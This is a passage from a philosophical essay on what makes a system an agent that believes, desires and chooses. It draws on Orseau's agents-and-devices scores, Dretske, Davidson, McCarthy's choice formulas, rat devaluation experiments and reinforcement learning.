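The test used a yellow triangle that moves one square at a time around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A possible device reacts only to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move. Six kinds of square and four moves make 24 situations, so there are 4^24, or roughly 10^14, possible fixed rules. A possible agent wants to reach one of the four balloons and knows the layout of the grid. The scores in the table are negative natural logarithms of probability, so the description with the lower score is more probable, and each point of difference multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 2.7.

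| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, though 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
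| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

Most of these results match what a human observer would say. The direct route to the magenta balloon is over 900 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The clumsy route to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there. The random walk has a 0.92 probability of coming from a device, but only because the formula has to divide all the probability between agent and device, even though neither explains the walk well.

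The score of the triangle that changes its mind depends heavily on which agents the observer considers. It is 30.30 if agents can occasionally switch goals, but 92.14 if they must keep one goal throughout, which makes the same path look like a device's. The wall-follower raises a similar doubt. Orseau and colleagues remark that a simple reaction explains its behavior better than a desire to avoid walls, but their experiment did not compare those two explanations. The only goals on the list were the four balloons, so the experiment showed only that this triangle was not trying to reach a balloon. It also never tested the method against made-up utility functions, since none was on the list.

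In the general version, if only length matters, a device description can include an all-purpose program for pursuing goals, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length. If computing time matters too, the opposite problem may arise, because the scheme doesn't count the time agents spend planning, and everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this with a heavier penalty on goals, for example 2^(−2ℓ). They give no argument for that particular number, and a different penalty could change whether close cases such as the thermostat count as agents.

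*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that *Agents and Devices* used only small grids, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) casts doubt on whether behavior could, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents. Even so, Orseau and colleagues have a good reply to the claim that talk of goals is empty, because we can often calculate whether including a goal improves a description. They acknowledge that the answer depends on the observer's knowledge and biases. Dennett could accept most of this, but anyone who wants to know what is inside the system needs another kind of account.

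### How learning gives a state its job

In 1985, Dretske compared machines with dogs and complained that the meaning of a machine's internal states explains nothing about what the machine does. In his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he tries to say how meaning could explain anything. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, cites his demand that a theory show how content affects behavior. Interpreting a machine's states as numbers does not meet this demand, since, as Egan says, such mappings are easy to find.

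Dretske's solution depends on separating two questions about behavior. Suppose a thermostat lights the furnace at three in the morning. We can ask why the furnace came on at three, and the answer is that the room had cooled and the thermostat's metal strip had bent. This is the triggering cause, the event that sets off the process. We can also ask why the bending of the strip lights the furnace rather than ringing the doorbell, and the answer is that an electrician ran the wires that way. This is the structuring cause, which set up the system so that the first event leads to the second.

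The electrician did connect the strip to the furnace because of what it indicates, since it bends when the room cools. But this mattered only because the electrician knew it and wanted a warm house, so the beliefs and desires that explain the wiring are the electrician's. In an animal, learning can connect an internal state to behavior because of what the state indicates, without anyone knowing what it indicates. Suppose a lever gives a rat food only while a lamp is lit.

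1. When the lamp is lit, light reaches the rat's eyes and produces a certain state in its brain. This state indicates that the lamp is lit, but so far it has no effect on the rat's paws.
2. The hungry rat presses the lever now and then. It gets food if the lamp is lit and nothing if the lamp is dark.
3. The food strengthens the link between the brain state and the pressing, so the state begins to cause presses. A state that had nothing to do with the lamp would not have become linked to the lever so reliably, because pressing would often have brought no food.
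4. The state now has the job of indicating that the lamp is lit, and it can fail at this job. If sunlight glinting off the bulb produces the state, the rat presses for nothing, and we can say that it has a false belief.

Once the rat has learned this, the lamp lighting up triggers each press. The structuring cause is that the brain state indicated a lit lamp during the learning. What the state is about therefore helps explain why it moves the paw. Dretske gives a parallel account of desire. Food rewards the rat only when it is hungry, so the pressing comes to depend on its hunger as well. Hunger is a desire for food because it makes food rewarding.

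On this account, neither the thermostat nor the calculator has beliefs, because people set up all their connections. The trained dog, which Dretske had earlier classed with machines, can have beliefs if learning linked its response to the smell. Dretske also excludes pure instinct. A moth inherits its reaction to the sound of bats, so natural selection set up the connection, as an electrician would in a machine. Nothing the moth's own states have indicated explains why they make it dive.

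A drawback of Dretske's account is that it makes belief depend on the past. Kip Werking's apple-picker, whom an alien made five seconds ago with a ready-made desire, has not learned anything yet. Dretske would have to say that he has no beliefs about the apple and no desire for it, although he does everything that an ordinary apple-picker does. In a similar case that Davidson described in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact replica of him. Davidson accepted that the replica would have no thoughts, because it had never learned its words from contact with the things they name. Most people find this hard to believe. Dennett's test gives the more natural answer that the replica does have beliefs, since we could predict its behavior perfectly well by attributing them to it. Bennett also rejects the appeal to origins. He thinks what matters is how an animal does or would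 behave in various surroundings, however it came to be that way. He is arguing against Dennett's claim that an animal's beliefs depend on its evolution, but his point applies to learning too.

We might keep the appeal of Dretske's idea by asking what a system would learn rather than what it has learned. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a definition of agency along these lines in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*. In *Discovering Agents*, they give the example of a rock that happens to be the ideal size for slowing the water in a pipe but would not change its size if the pipe were wider. If someone connected the thermostat's switch to a cooler, the thermostat would still close the switch in a cold room and make the room colder. The rat would in time stop pressing a lever that no longer gave food, and the apple-picker would presumably stop picking apples that made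 him ill. This version doesn't explain how a state got its meaning, which was Dretske's aim, but it distinguishes the same systems from one another without the awkward result about the newly made man.

### One belief needs many others

Davidson thought it makes no sense for a creature to have only one belief, as Dretske's rat could about a lamp. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he discusses a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and stands barking under the oak. Although it seems natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, it isn't clear whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, even if the oak is that tree. Davidson argues that nobody can have a belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. There is no fixed list of these beliefs,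 but someone who had none of them would not be thinking of a tree.

This view is called holism about belief, and Davidson adds that the whole network must be largely rational. Suppose we credit a person with believing both that there is tea in the tin and that the tin is empty. If they show no sign of confusion or a change of mind, we should suspect that we have misunderstood them. Mistakes make sense only against a background of beliefs that fit together and are mostly true. Dennett makes much the same point in *True Believers*. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool arrives at this error through true beliefs, such as that he is in a bar and that the stool is about a yard away.

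The thermostat fails this test. McCarthy thinks that its three beliefs are consistent because they are independent, but to a holist this independence shows that they are not beliefs. McCarthy refuses on principle to argue with anyone who says that a machine must also do something else before it can have a mental quality. He wants to ascribe such qualities one at a time, since the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds". This policy is reasonable for an engineer describing a heating system, but it does not answer Davidson, who asks what would make a state of the strip mean that the room is cold rather than that the tank is low. Dennett, who imagined giving the thermostat eyes and knowledge of geography, had seen the need for something like a network.

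A calculator's answers agree with one another across millions of sums, more reliably than a person's do, but they are all arithmetic. Nothing in the machine connects the numeral 2 with two apples or two people, or with anything it might try to get. The network Davidson has in mind includes desires, and we can tell what people believe partly from what they do to get what they want.

Davidson went on to argue that only creatures with language have beliefs. He claimed that believing something requires understanding that one could be wrong, and that only communication with others could provide this understanding. On this view, the rat and the dog have no beliefs. This goes well beyond holism, and it is less convincing. Beckermann's dog Hasso responds to the bell differently depending on how hungry he is and whether the door is shut, so his states already depend on one another to some extent.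 The puzzle about the oak may show only that English sentences are too precise to describe what a dog thinks. Dennett notes that speech can force precision on people too. A customer who asks for baked beans and is asked "How many?" has to come up with a more exact desire than the one he had.

If we accept that much, the rat that presses its lever under the lamp has a modest belief and a modest desire, which together help explain why it presses. It does not follow that the rat chose to press. It may only have learned to press when it is hungry and the lamp is lit, without thinking about what pressing leads to or what else it could do.

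## Reacting to a situation and comparing consequences

An observer cannot tell from watching the trained rat press its lever whether the lamp simply triggers the pressing or the rat expects food from pressing and nothing from grooming or sleeping. John McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, but he thought a system chooses only if it considers the consequences of its possible actions.

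### McCarthy's two formulas

*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) divides the mechanism behind an action into two parts. One part works out which actions are available and what would result from each. The other picks the action with the preferred result, and the system performs it. Both parts can be completely deterministic. McCarthy calls this free will, but adds that anyone who objects to the name on philosophical grounds may call it imitation free will.

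He states the theory in situation calculus, a logical language that AI researchers use for reasoning about actions. Result(a, s) is the situation that would follow from action a in situation s. Does(actor, a, s) is the event of the actor doing a in s, and Occurs means that an event really happens. For an actor with two available actions, a1 and a2, the formulas are

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s), s), s)

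Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2.

The actor does whatever it chooses. It chooses a1 if it prefers the result of a1 to the result of a2. Otherwise it chooses a2, including when it is indifferent between the results.

In McCarthy's example, greedy John is in situation S0 and can do A1, which leads to S1, or A2, which leads to S2. He would have $2 million in S1 and $1 million in S2, and he prefers any situation in which he has more money. He therefore prefers Result(A1, S0) to Result(A2, S0), so Choose yields A1, and he does A1. If the sums were swapped, he would do A2 under the same formulas.

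The list of John's actions and their results does not determine what he will do until we add his preference and the rule for choosing. McCarthy therefore describes choosing as a deterministic process that uses a non-deterministic theory as a tool. John was never going to do A2, but his mechanism has to represent the result of A2 in order to compare it with the $2 million. In what sense he could have done A2 is a separate question.

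The theory requires little else. The results John compares are simplified situations that contain only what his decision needs, so he does not have to predict the complete future state of the world. He also does not have to know that he is choosing, or be able to talk about it. McCarthy thought greedy John might be about as simple as a system can be and still meet his definition.

In another respect the theory is demanding, because it excludes much of what people do. McCarthy points out that comparing consequences is often too slow, and that training and practice often replace it with an automatic response. Blinking when something flies at the eye is not a choice, but deciding whether to push through a thorny bush after weighing the risk to one's eyes is. A person who drinks tea every morning without thinking about coffee would also not be choosing. That sounds wrong, since we would normally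 say this person chose tea. McCarthy could reply that the person chose tea on some earlier morning, and would start comparing again if the tea ran out.

### Choice machines and situation-action machines

In *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2006) draws much the same distinction, between "situation-action" machinery and "prediction-value" machinery. A situation-action machine uses rules that map a situation directly to an output, without predicting what other outputs would lead to. A choice machine uses prediction-value machinery to work out what would follow from each option, and acts on the comparison. McCarthy read the book before publication and thought its idea of choice corresponded pretty well to his own.

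In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) describes an agent in a computer-generated world that will get fruit if it moves right and fall off a cliff if it moves left. The agent works out both results, assigns a positive value to the fruit and a negative one to the fall, and moves right. The world's program fixes everything that happens, including this move, but Drescher thinks the agent still makes a choice. He supports this with the same comparison to addition that Yudkowsky uses.

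A situation-action machine could make the same move as the choice machine by following the rule "if there is fruit on the right and a cliff on the left, go right". The two machines differ in how much they must revise when something changes. If the fruit turns out to be poisonous, the choice machine only has to lower the value it assigns to fruit to avoid it everywhere, while the situation-action machine needs a new version of every rule that leads to fruit.

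Drescher argues that a designer who wanted agents to achieve their goals would make them choice machines, and that natural selection would favor choice machines too. He compares them with agents that act at random and with fatalists, who see no point in doing anything because the future is already fixed. Both are weak competitors. A situation-action machine with good rules would be a stronger one, since it would do as well as a choice machine in a world that never changed and would react faster.

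### Identical moves from different mechanisms

Noughts and crosses shows that the distinction concerns what happens inside a system. McCarthy notes that the usual program for this game considers its possible moves, but that the game has few enough positions for another program to look up every move in a table. Fewer than 5,000 unfinished positions can arise. Suppose the squares are numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, crosses hold 1 and 2, noughts hold 4 and 5, and it is crosses' turn. The look-ahead program tries 7 and finds that noughts would win by taking 6. It then tries 3, finds that this completes a row, and plays it. The table program looks up the position, finds 3 in its entry, and plays that.

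The table program and the look-ahead program would play every game identically, but according to McCarthy only the look-ahead program chooses its moves. He says that his criterion is not behavioristic. Somebody had to work out good moves to fill in the table, so a comparison did take place, but before the game and outside the program.

We could try to tell the table apart from the look-ahead program by changing the aim of the game so that three in a row loses. We would only have to swap the look-ahead program's scores for winning and losing, and it would start to avoid square 3, while the table would keep playing it. But someone could have already added rows for the reversed game to the table, and the two programs would match again. A large enough table could pass any fixed list of tests.

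Ned Block used this point against behavioral tests of intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine built to pass an hour-long Turing test. A large team of programmers has written down every sensible conversation that could fit into that time. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it looks for one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would answer as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

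One objection to Block's machine, which answers from a table of stored conversations, is that nobody could build it, because it would have to store far more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only needed to be conceivable, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a fair reply to anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to pass the Turing test. But we can still treat behavior as evidence of intelligence, because no real system that talks sensibly for an hour could be working from such a table.

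McCarthy relied on the same kind of practical limit. When he wrote, chess programs used tables for endings with five or fewer pieces, but the full game has far too many positions for a table. He conjectured that successful programs for the full game must compare consequences. That conjecture now looks doubtful. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a neural network on 10 million games that a conventional chess program had annotated. The network estimates how good each legal move is without trying out any replies. Playing the move with the highest estimate, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. However, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a different network internally represents good future moves, although nobody programmed it to. A program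 without a search routine may therefore still look ahead, and we have to examine its internal workings to find out.

### Spoiling the reward

We can't inspect how a rat selects an action the way we can read a program, but psychologists can run a test roughly like reversing the aim of the noughts-and-crosses programs. They change how much the rat values an outcome and see whether its behavior changes accordingly. The classic version is in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981).

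1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food. They also receive a different food that does not depend on pressing.
2. In sessions without the lever, some of the rats become ill after eating the food they had earned by pressing, because the experimenters inject them with lithium chloride. Other rats become ill after eating the other food. Each group comes to refuse the food that preceded its illness.
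3. All the rats get the lever back, but pressing it no longer brings any food.

The rats that had come to dislike the food from the lever pressed less than the others. No food arrives in the last step, because otherwise a rat could learn from each press that pressing brings something nasty. To press less without this feedback, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now unpleasant. A mere link between seeing the lever and pressing it would be as strong as before, since the illness never followed a press.

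Adams (1982) found in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* that practice can remove the effect. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after they were put off the food. Rats that had made 500 went on pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food, although they would not have eaten it. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed action and the second habit. This fits McCarthy's remark that practice replaces comparison with an automatic response.

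The number of presses does not seem to be what turns an action into a habit. Dickinson argued in 1985 that a habit forms when a highly trained animal presses so steadily that it no longer notices food becoming more or less frequent as it presses more or less. Bouton's (2021) *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* reviews experiments that suggest another explanation. Rats that could press for food throughout a long session formed a habit after about 360 rewards. Other rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone, and only about half of the tones brought any. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, these rats still pressed less when the food was spoiled. When every tone brought food, however, the pressing did become a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable.

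He also found that an unexpected reward or a move to different surroundings can make the rat's habitual pressing depend on its goal again. The habit therefore seems to suppress the rat's knowledge of what pressing leads to without erasing it. This supports the suggestion that someone who takes tea out of habit would start comparing again if something unusual happened.

Other results are harder to fit into a simple progression from action to habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats ignored the spoiling of their food after 2 and 8 training sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. The early and late groups were not in the same state. When a second, unfamiliar lever was also available, the rats with 31 sessions reliably preferred the one they had trained on, but the beginners did not. The beginners may not yet have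 known what their pressing did.

A failure to respond to devaluation is also weak evidence of habit, because this negative result may only mean that the devaluation didn't work well enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation can make people's goal-directed actions look like habits. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that no established test gives positive evidence of habit, and they tried to develop one by training rats to make a different response to each of two signals, both for the same food. The rats ignored the devaluation but still made the trained response to each signal, as we would expect if the signals were controlling the behavior.

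A positive result is easier to interpret. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a version without illness, in which mice pressed a lever for a flavored drink. Before one test they had 45 minutes to fill up on the flavor they had earned, and before another they filled up on a different flavor. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavor. They drank similar amounts both times, so a full stomach doesn't explain the difference.

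### Criteria for belief and desire

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned these experiments into a test for intentional states in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). They propose that an animal's behavior counts as an intentional action only if it meets two criteria. The desire criterion requires that the behavior change appropriately when its outcome's value to the animal changes. The devaluation experiments test this. The belief criterion requires that the behavior depend on the causal relation between the action and its outcome.

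Psychologists can test the belief criterion by making the action useless while the rewards continue. A simple measure of how much an action contributes is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose food follows a press 20% of the time and never arrives otherwise, so ΔP is 0.2. The experimenter then adds free food, so that food arrives 20% of the time whether or not the rat presses. Food follows presses as often as before, but ΔP is now 0. A rat that knows what its pressing achieves should press less. If food merely strengthened whatever movement came before it, pressing should not fall off in this way.

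Some behavior that looks purposeful fails the belief criterion. Heyes and Dickinson discuss an experiment with chicks that Wayne Hershberger published in 1986. When a chick walked towards its food bowl, the bowl moved away twice as fast, and when the chick walked away, the bowl followed it. The chick could reach the food only by walking away. Even with a lot of practice, the chicks did not learn to do this and kept chasing the bowl. They wanted the food in some sense, but their approach did not depend on whether approaching worked.

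In Dretske's account, the rat believes that the lamp is lit, whereas Heyes and Dickinson test whether the rat believes that pressing brings food. An overtrained rat could press because it believes the lamp is lit, without using the belief about pressing. So a belief can help explain what an animal does even if the animal has not considered any consequences.

Meeting both criteria is still not quite enough for a choice in McCarthy's sense. A rat with one lever might think of the food, feel disgust and press less, without considering anything else it could do. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla (1985) came closer to testing this in *Postconditioning Devaluation of a Reinforcer Affects Instrumental Responding*. They trained rats to perform two actions, each for a different food, and then put the rats off one of the foods. The rats did less of the action that had earned that food and kept up the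 other. This shows that they knew which action led to which food, but the tendencies to perform the two actions might still compete without the rat considering both results together.

### Following the prize

McCarthy doubted that any animal considers the consequences of alternative actions. He had heard from Dennett that apes might, though, and he hoped someone would test them. In the experiment he proposed, an ape can push a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off a shelf on that side. The prize hits a baffle, a plate that deflects it to either the ape or a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus, and the experimenter resets the baffle before each trial.

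With a single baffle, the ape could simply learn which way to push for each setting. McCarthy therefore suggested a series of six baffles, each with two positions, which gives 2^6 = 64 settings. If an ape trained on 32 of them solved the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it could follow the prize from bounce to bounce in its mind. Guessing would get all 32 right only about once in 4 billion attempts.

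The result would depend on how the baffles were arranged, which McCarthy does not specify. If the last baffle alone determined who got the prize, the ape could learn to look only at that baffle and succeed in all 64 settings. A good version of the experiment would have to rule out every such shortcut. Even then, an ape could succeed by imagining only a push to the left, and pushing right whenever the left push would give its rival the prize. It would be predicting the consequence of one action, but perhaps not comparing the consequences of both.

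The baffles in McCarthy's test change what the ape's actions lead to but leave the prize just as attractive, so the test is closer to the belief criterion. The devaluation test changes how attractive the outcome is while, as far as the rat knows, its action still has the same effect. An animal that passed both kinds of test would be a good candidate for a choice machine, because its behavior would be hard to explain by a stock of ready-made responses.

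In *Younger Apes and Human Children Plan Their Moves in a Maze Task* (2014), Christoph Völter and Josep Call report an experiment of the kind McCarthy had hoped for. Twelve great apes had to move a reward down the levels of an upright maze through gaps, some of which led to traps. The researchers moved the traps around, so the right first move depended on what lay below. The younger apes and five-year-old children planned up to two steps ahead, while four-year-olds planned only one. McCarthy's view that almost no animal compares consequences was probably too pessimistic, at least about apes.

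McCarthy's prejudice was that a frog that sees two flies reacts directly to what it sees. He would give this up if the brain area that responds to the taste of a fly became active for each visible fly in turn, and the frog then consistently picked one according to the taste. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported something similar in rats in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point* (2007). When a rat paused at a fork in a maze, brain cells that normally signal its location briefly signalled places further along one path and then along the other. The rat seemed to be representing where each path led. The recordings do not show that it evaluated what it would find there, so they are better evidence that an animal represents its options in turn than that it chooses between them by their consequences.

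### Stored values and models

Reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards which actions to take, has a close counterpart to the distinction between habit and goal-directed action. A model-free program keeps a number Q(a) for each action a in a given situation, which estimates how much reward the action brings. In the simplest case, it updates the estimate after each reward r by the rule

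Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fast it learns. A model-based program stores how likely each outcome o is after an action, P(o | a), and separately how much that outcome is worth at the moment, U(o). When it has to act, it calculates

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

adding up over the possible outcomes.

Suppose that a pellet is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and α is 0.1. After 20 rewarded presses, the model-free program's estimate for pressing has risen from 0 to about 0.88. The model-based program has recorded that pressing always brings a pellet, so it calculates a value of 1. Both programs press. If an experimenter then spoils the pellets, making each worth −1, the model-based program calculates −1 for pressing and stops at once. The model-free program's estimate is still 0.88, because it has not pressed since the change. If its presses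 now bring no pellets, the estimate takes seven presses to fall below half its old value. The model-free program behaves like the overtrained rat, and the model-based program behaves like the rat that is still goal-directed.

In *Uncertainty-Based Competition between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control* (2005), Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested that the brain uses both methods and relies on whichever gives the more certain estimate at the time. Stored values become more reliable with experience, which would explain why practice tends to produce habits.

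The philosopher Patrick Butlin applied the distinction to agency in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2023). He argues that artificial reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Those that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can also do what he thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons. A model-based program's reason for pressing is that pressing leads to a pellet and the pellet is worth having. The program represents both facts, whereas a model-free program has only the number 0.88.

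A model-free program does more than a plain situation-action machine, because it can compare its numbers for several actions and take the highest. McCarthy considered a more general version of his theory that would cover this, in which the actor prefers one action to another without reference to their results. He doubted this version because he could not see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between their results. A model-free program has its ranking only because of the results of past actions, but it keeps no record of those results. It selects among options without considering their consequences. The chess network that rates moves without trying out replies may be another example.

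### Whether comparing is only more computing

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that anybody chooses. Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, discusses what would follow if thinking were the computation of functions. One consequence, he argues, is that people do not make decisions in the ordinary sense of the word. He describes his own indecision about whether to work on his paper or watch football on television. Football would be more fun, but his duties to himself and to others count for more, so the paper gets the higher score. On the ordinary view, he still has to exercise his will before anything happens. On the computational view, he only runs a procedure like this:

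IF duties outweigh desire for fun, THEN work on paper, ELSE watch football.

Dietrich concludes that "Humans do not choose, they merely compute," because once an agent has evaluated a condition, the next step follows automatically, leaving no role for a will.

Some decisions are a struggle, which seems to show the will at work. Dietrich suggests that in these cases two goals interfere with the decision procedure. Whenever duty outweighs fun, the goal of watching football lowers the importance of duty and restarts the procedure. Whenever fun outweighs duty, the goal of writing raises the importance of duty. If this went on for a million rounds, an emergency routine would take over and might flip a coin. To the person deciding, this could feel like agonizing over the decision and finally making an effort of will.

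Dietrich is right that a mechanism that compares consequences leaves nothing for a separate will to do. A will that always followed the scores would make no difference. If it sometimes went against them, it would do so either for a reason, which should have been part of the scoring, or for no reason, which looks more like an accident than a decision. But this argument counts only against the theory that choosing requires a separate will. McCarthy's formula for Choose is itself an "if ... then ... else", and he never supposed that anything more had to happen after the comparison.

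The word "merely" is also misleading because the conditions differ. A thermostat's behavior fits the rule "IF the room is below the setting, THEN heat", which has the same form as Dietrich's procedure. But the thermostat's condition concerns only the present temperature, while greedy John's concerns what would result from each of his two actions. Both are branching, but that description omits the feature that McCarthy and Drescher use to define choice.

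Dietrich himself insists on such a difference in the case of multiplication. He compares a device that works out 4 × 7 by adding four sevens with one that looks up the answer in a stored table. Both devices compute, but he says that only the one that adds is a multiplier, since someone must already know the products to build the table. If a device can compute and also really multiply, the fact that it computes is no reason to deny that it really chooses. Dietrich would have to show that choosing requires something no computation could supply, and the only such thing he proposes is the will.

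### Whether the chess computer needs a choice

List has the opposite worry, that McCarthy's kind of definition is too generous. He considers a chess computer that examines every legal move and plays the one rated best by its objective function, the formula that scores moves. He points out that we can describe this computer without mentioning options or goals, as a system whose states are board positions and whose rule takes each position to a unique next one. He thinks this description explains the computer's behavior as well as saying that it chooses its moves. In his view, we should credit a system with free will only if treating it as a choice-making agent is clearly the better explanation, as it often is with people. The chess computer and the thermostat both fail this test, according to List.

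List mentions in a footnote the possible reply that we have not really eliminated the choice if we need the objective function to state the rule that takes one position to the next. Chess has more than 10^40 positions, too many to write out the rule position by position, so a usable statement of it has to be something like "it plays the move with the highest score". By the standard of Orseau and colleagues, who prefer short descriptions, this favors treating the chess computer as an agent, but it gives little reason to treat the thermostat as one.

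The redescription also fits a giant table of moves just as well as it fits the program, so we cannot use it to show that the program doesn't compare its moves. List treats a good explanation as only evidence of what a system is like. For a chess program we have better evidence, because we can read the code and find the part that tries out each move.

List's test also makes choice depend on how complicated a system is. If determinism is true, a person could also be fully described as a series of physical states, but the description would be far too long for anyone to use. List accepts that the same reasoning applies to AI, and says that a system might qualify if it were so complex that the only practical way to explain it was as an agent. McCarthy disagreed with Dennett on a similar point and saw no reason why a system must be complex to have free will in McCarthy's sense. McCarthy is right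 if the question is only whether a system selects by comparing consequences, since a simple noughts and crosses program does that. Complexity matters more to whether the system has beliefs and desires, which List also requires for free will. Davidson thought that these require a network of other beliefs and wants, and a chess program's scores have nothing like that network.

McCarthy takes preferences as given in his formulas. He says that a substantial theory of Prefers is beyond the scope of his article, and John is greedy only because one line of the theory makes him so. Similarly, a programmer decided that the chess program should score a win above a loss. The programmer could easily reverse the scoring, and the program would then compare its moves just as thoroughly in order to lose.

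## When a choice is the agent's own

A chess program seems to have its programmer's aims and none of its own, since the programmer can set it to lose as easily as to win. Someone might say that the person at the breakfast table is in the same position, since nobody picks their own liking for tea. To judge this comparison, we need to know how an act must relate to a person's desires to count as that person's own.

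### Acting because of a reason

Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) defends the old, common-sense view that someone's reason for an act is a cause of it. A "primary reason", in his terms, consists of a desire, in the broad sense, to perform acts of a certain kind and a belief that the act is of that kind. The desire doesn't have to include a judgment that the act is worth doing. In Davidson's example, a man has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it a good idea, even when he gives in.

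A primary reason shows what the agent saw in an act. This justifies the act in a weak sense, and only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly warns a prowler that somebody is home. The person did one thing, which we can describe in several ways. Wanting to turn on the light is a reason for flipping the switch but not for warning the prowler.

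Justification is not enough, because someone can have one reason for an act and yet do it for another. Davidson imagines a person who is poisoning Charles, wants to save Charles pain, and also wants him out of the way. Either desire, together with the belief that the poison will kill him, would justify the act in the thin sense. We therefore can't tell from a complete list of the poisoner's beliefs and desires whether this is a mercy killing. Davidson thinks it depends on which desire caused the act. The poisoner may even be wrong about which desire that was, and sincerely name the more flattering motive.

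Davidson's opponents, such as the philosopher A. I. Melden, thought that a reason explains an act by fitting it into a familiar pattern. On their view, we understand why a driver raised his arm once we see that he was coming to a turn and knew he ought to signal. Davidson replied that this could be true of a driver who raised his arm for some other reason, perhaps to wave to a friend. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to find another meaning for "because" in "he raised his arm because he wanted to signal".

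Some causal theories also have trouble with people who have two reasons for an act. In *Willing and Wanting*, Vogelmann (2021) considers someone who acts purely to help another person, while knowing that the act will also serve a goal of their own. If desires were forces that push us into action, both desires should push this person, and it is hard to see how only one could be the motive. Vogelmann concludes that people have a will, a capacity for practical reasoning that settles which goal an act is for, and that its activity can't be reduced to that of desires. Dietrich's complaint that a will would have nothing left to do after the scoring doesn't quite apply here, since the same act scores highest whichever goal the person adopts. But a causal theorist can reply that a possible cause may be present without operating. If a house contains both a faulty wire and a candle too close to the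 curtains, an investigator can still find that the wire started the fire. The theorist then has to say what it takes for a desire to operate in the right way, which turned out to be harder than Davidson had hoped in 1963.

### The climber's grip

Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They justify letting go, in the thin sense, and they also cause it. Yet he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

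Deviance can also occur outside the body. In a case that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his intended victim and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that an act is intentional only if events roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning. The man's reasoning went from the trigger to the bullet to the wound and did not include the pigs, so on this view he did not kill his victim intentionally. Davidson wasn't sure that this proposal succeeds even with the pigs, and he thought it could not help with the climber, because there the deviance occurs between the desire and the movement of the hand. Requiring that the climber also want to loosen his hold doesn't help either, because that desire might unnerve him too.

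Alvin Goldman suggested in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) that desires and beliefs must cause an act in a characteristic way, and that describing this way is a job for scientists rather than philosophers. This may be true of human beings, but it doesn't help us tell whether animals or machines act for reasons, since their mechanisms may be quite different from ours.

Other philosophers require that the intention cause the movement directly, so that no attack of nerves can come between them. But there are always many steps between an event in the brain and the movement of a hand, and we would still have to say which of them are acceptable.

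A more promising repair requires the movement to depend in detail on what the agent intends. Christopher Peacocke developed this idea in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). A climber who decides to let out a little rope lets out a little, and would have let out more if he had decided to. The unnerved climber's trembling determines how far his fingers open. John Bishop, in *Natural Agency* (1989), added that the agent should be able to correct the movement while making it. Researchers could look for both features in people, animals and machines.

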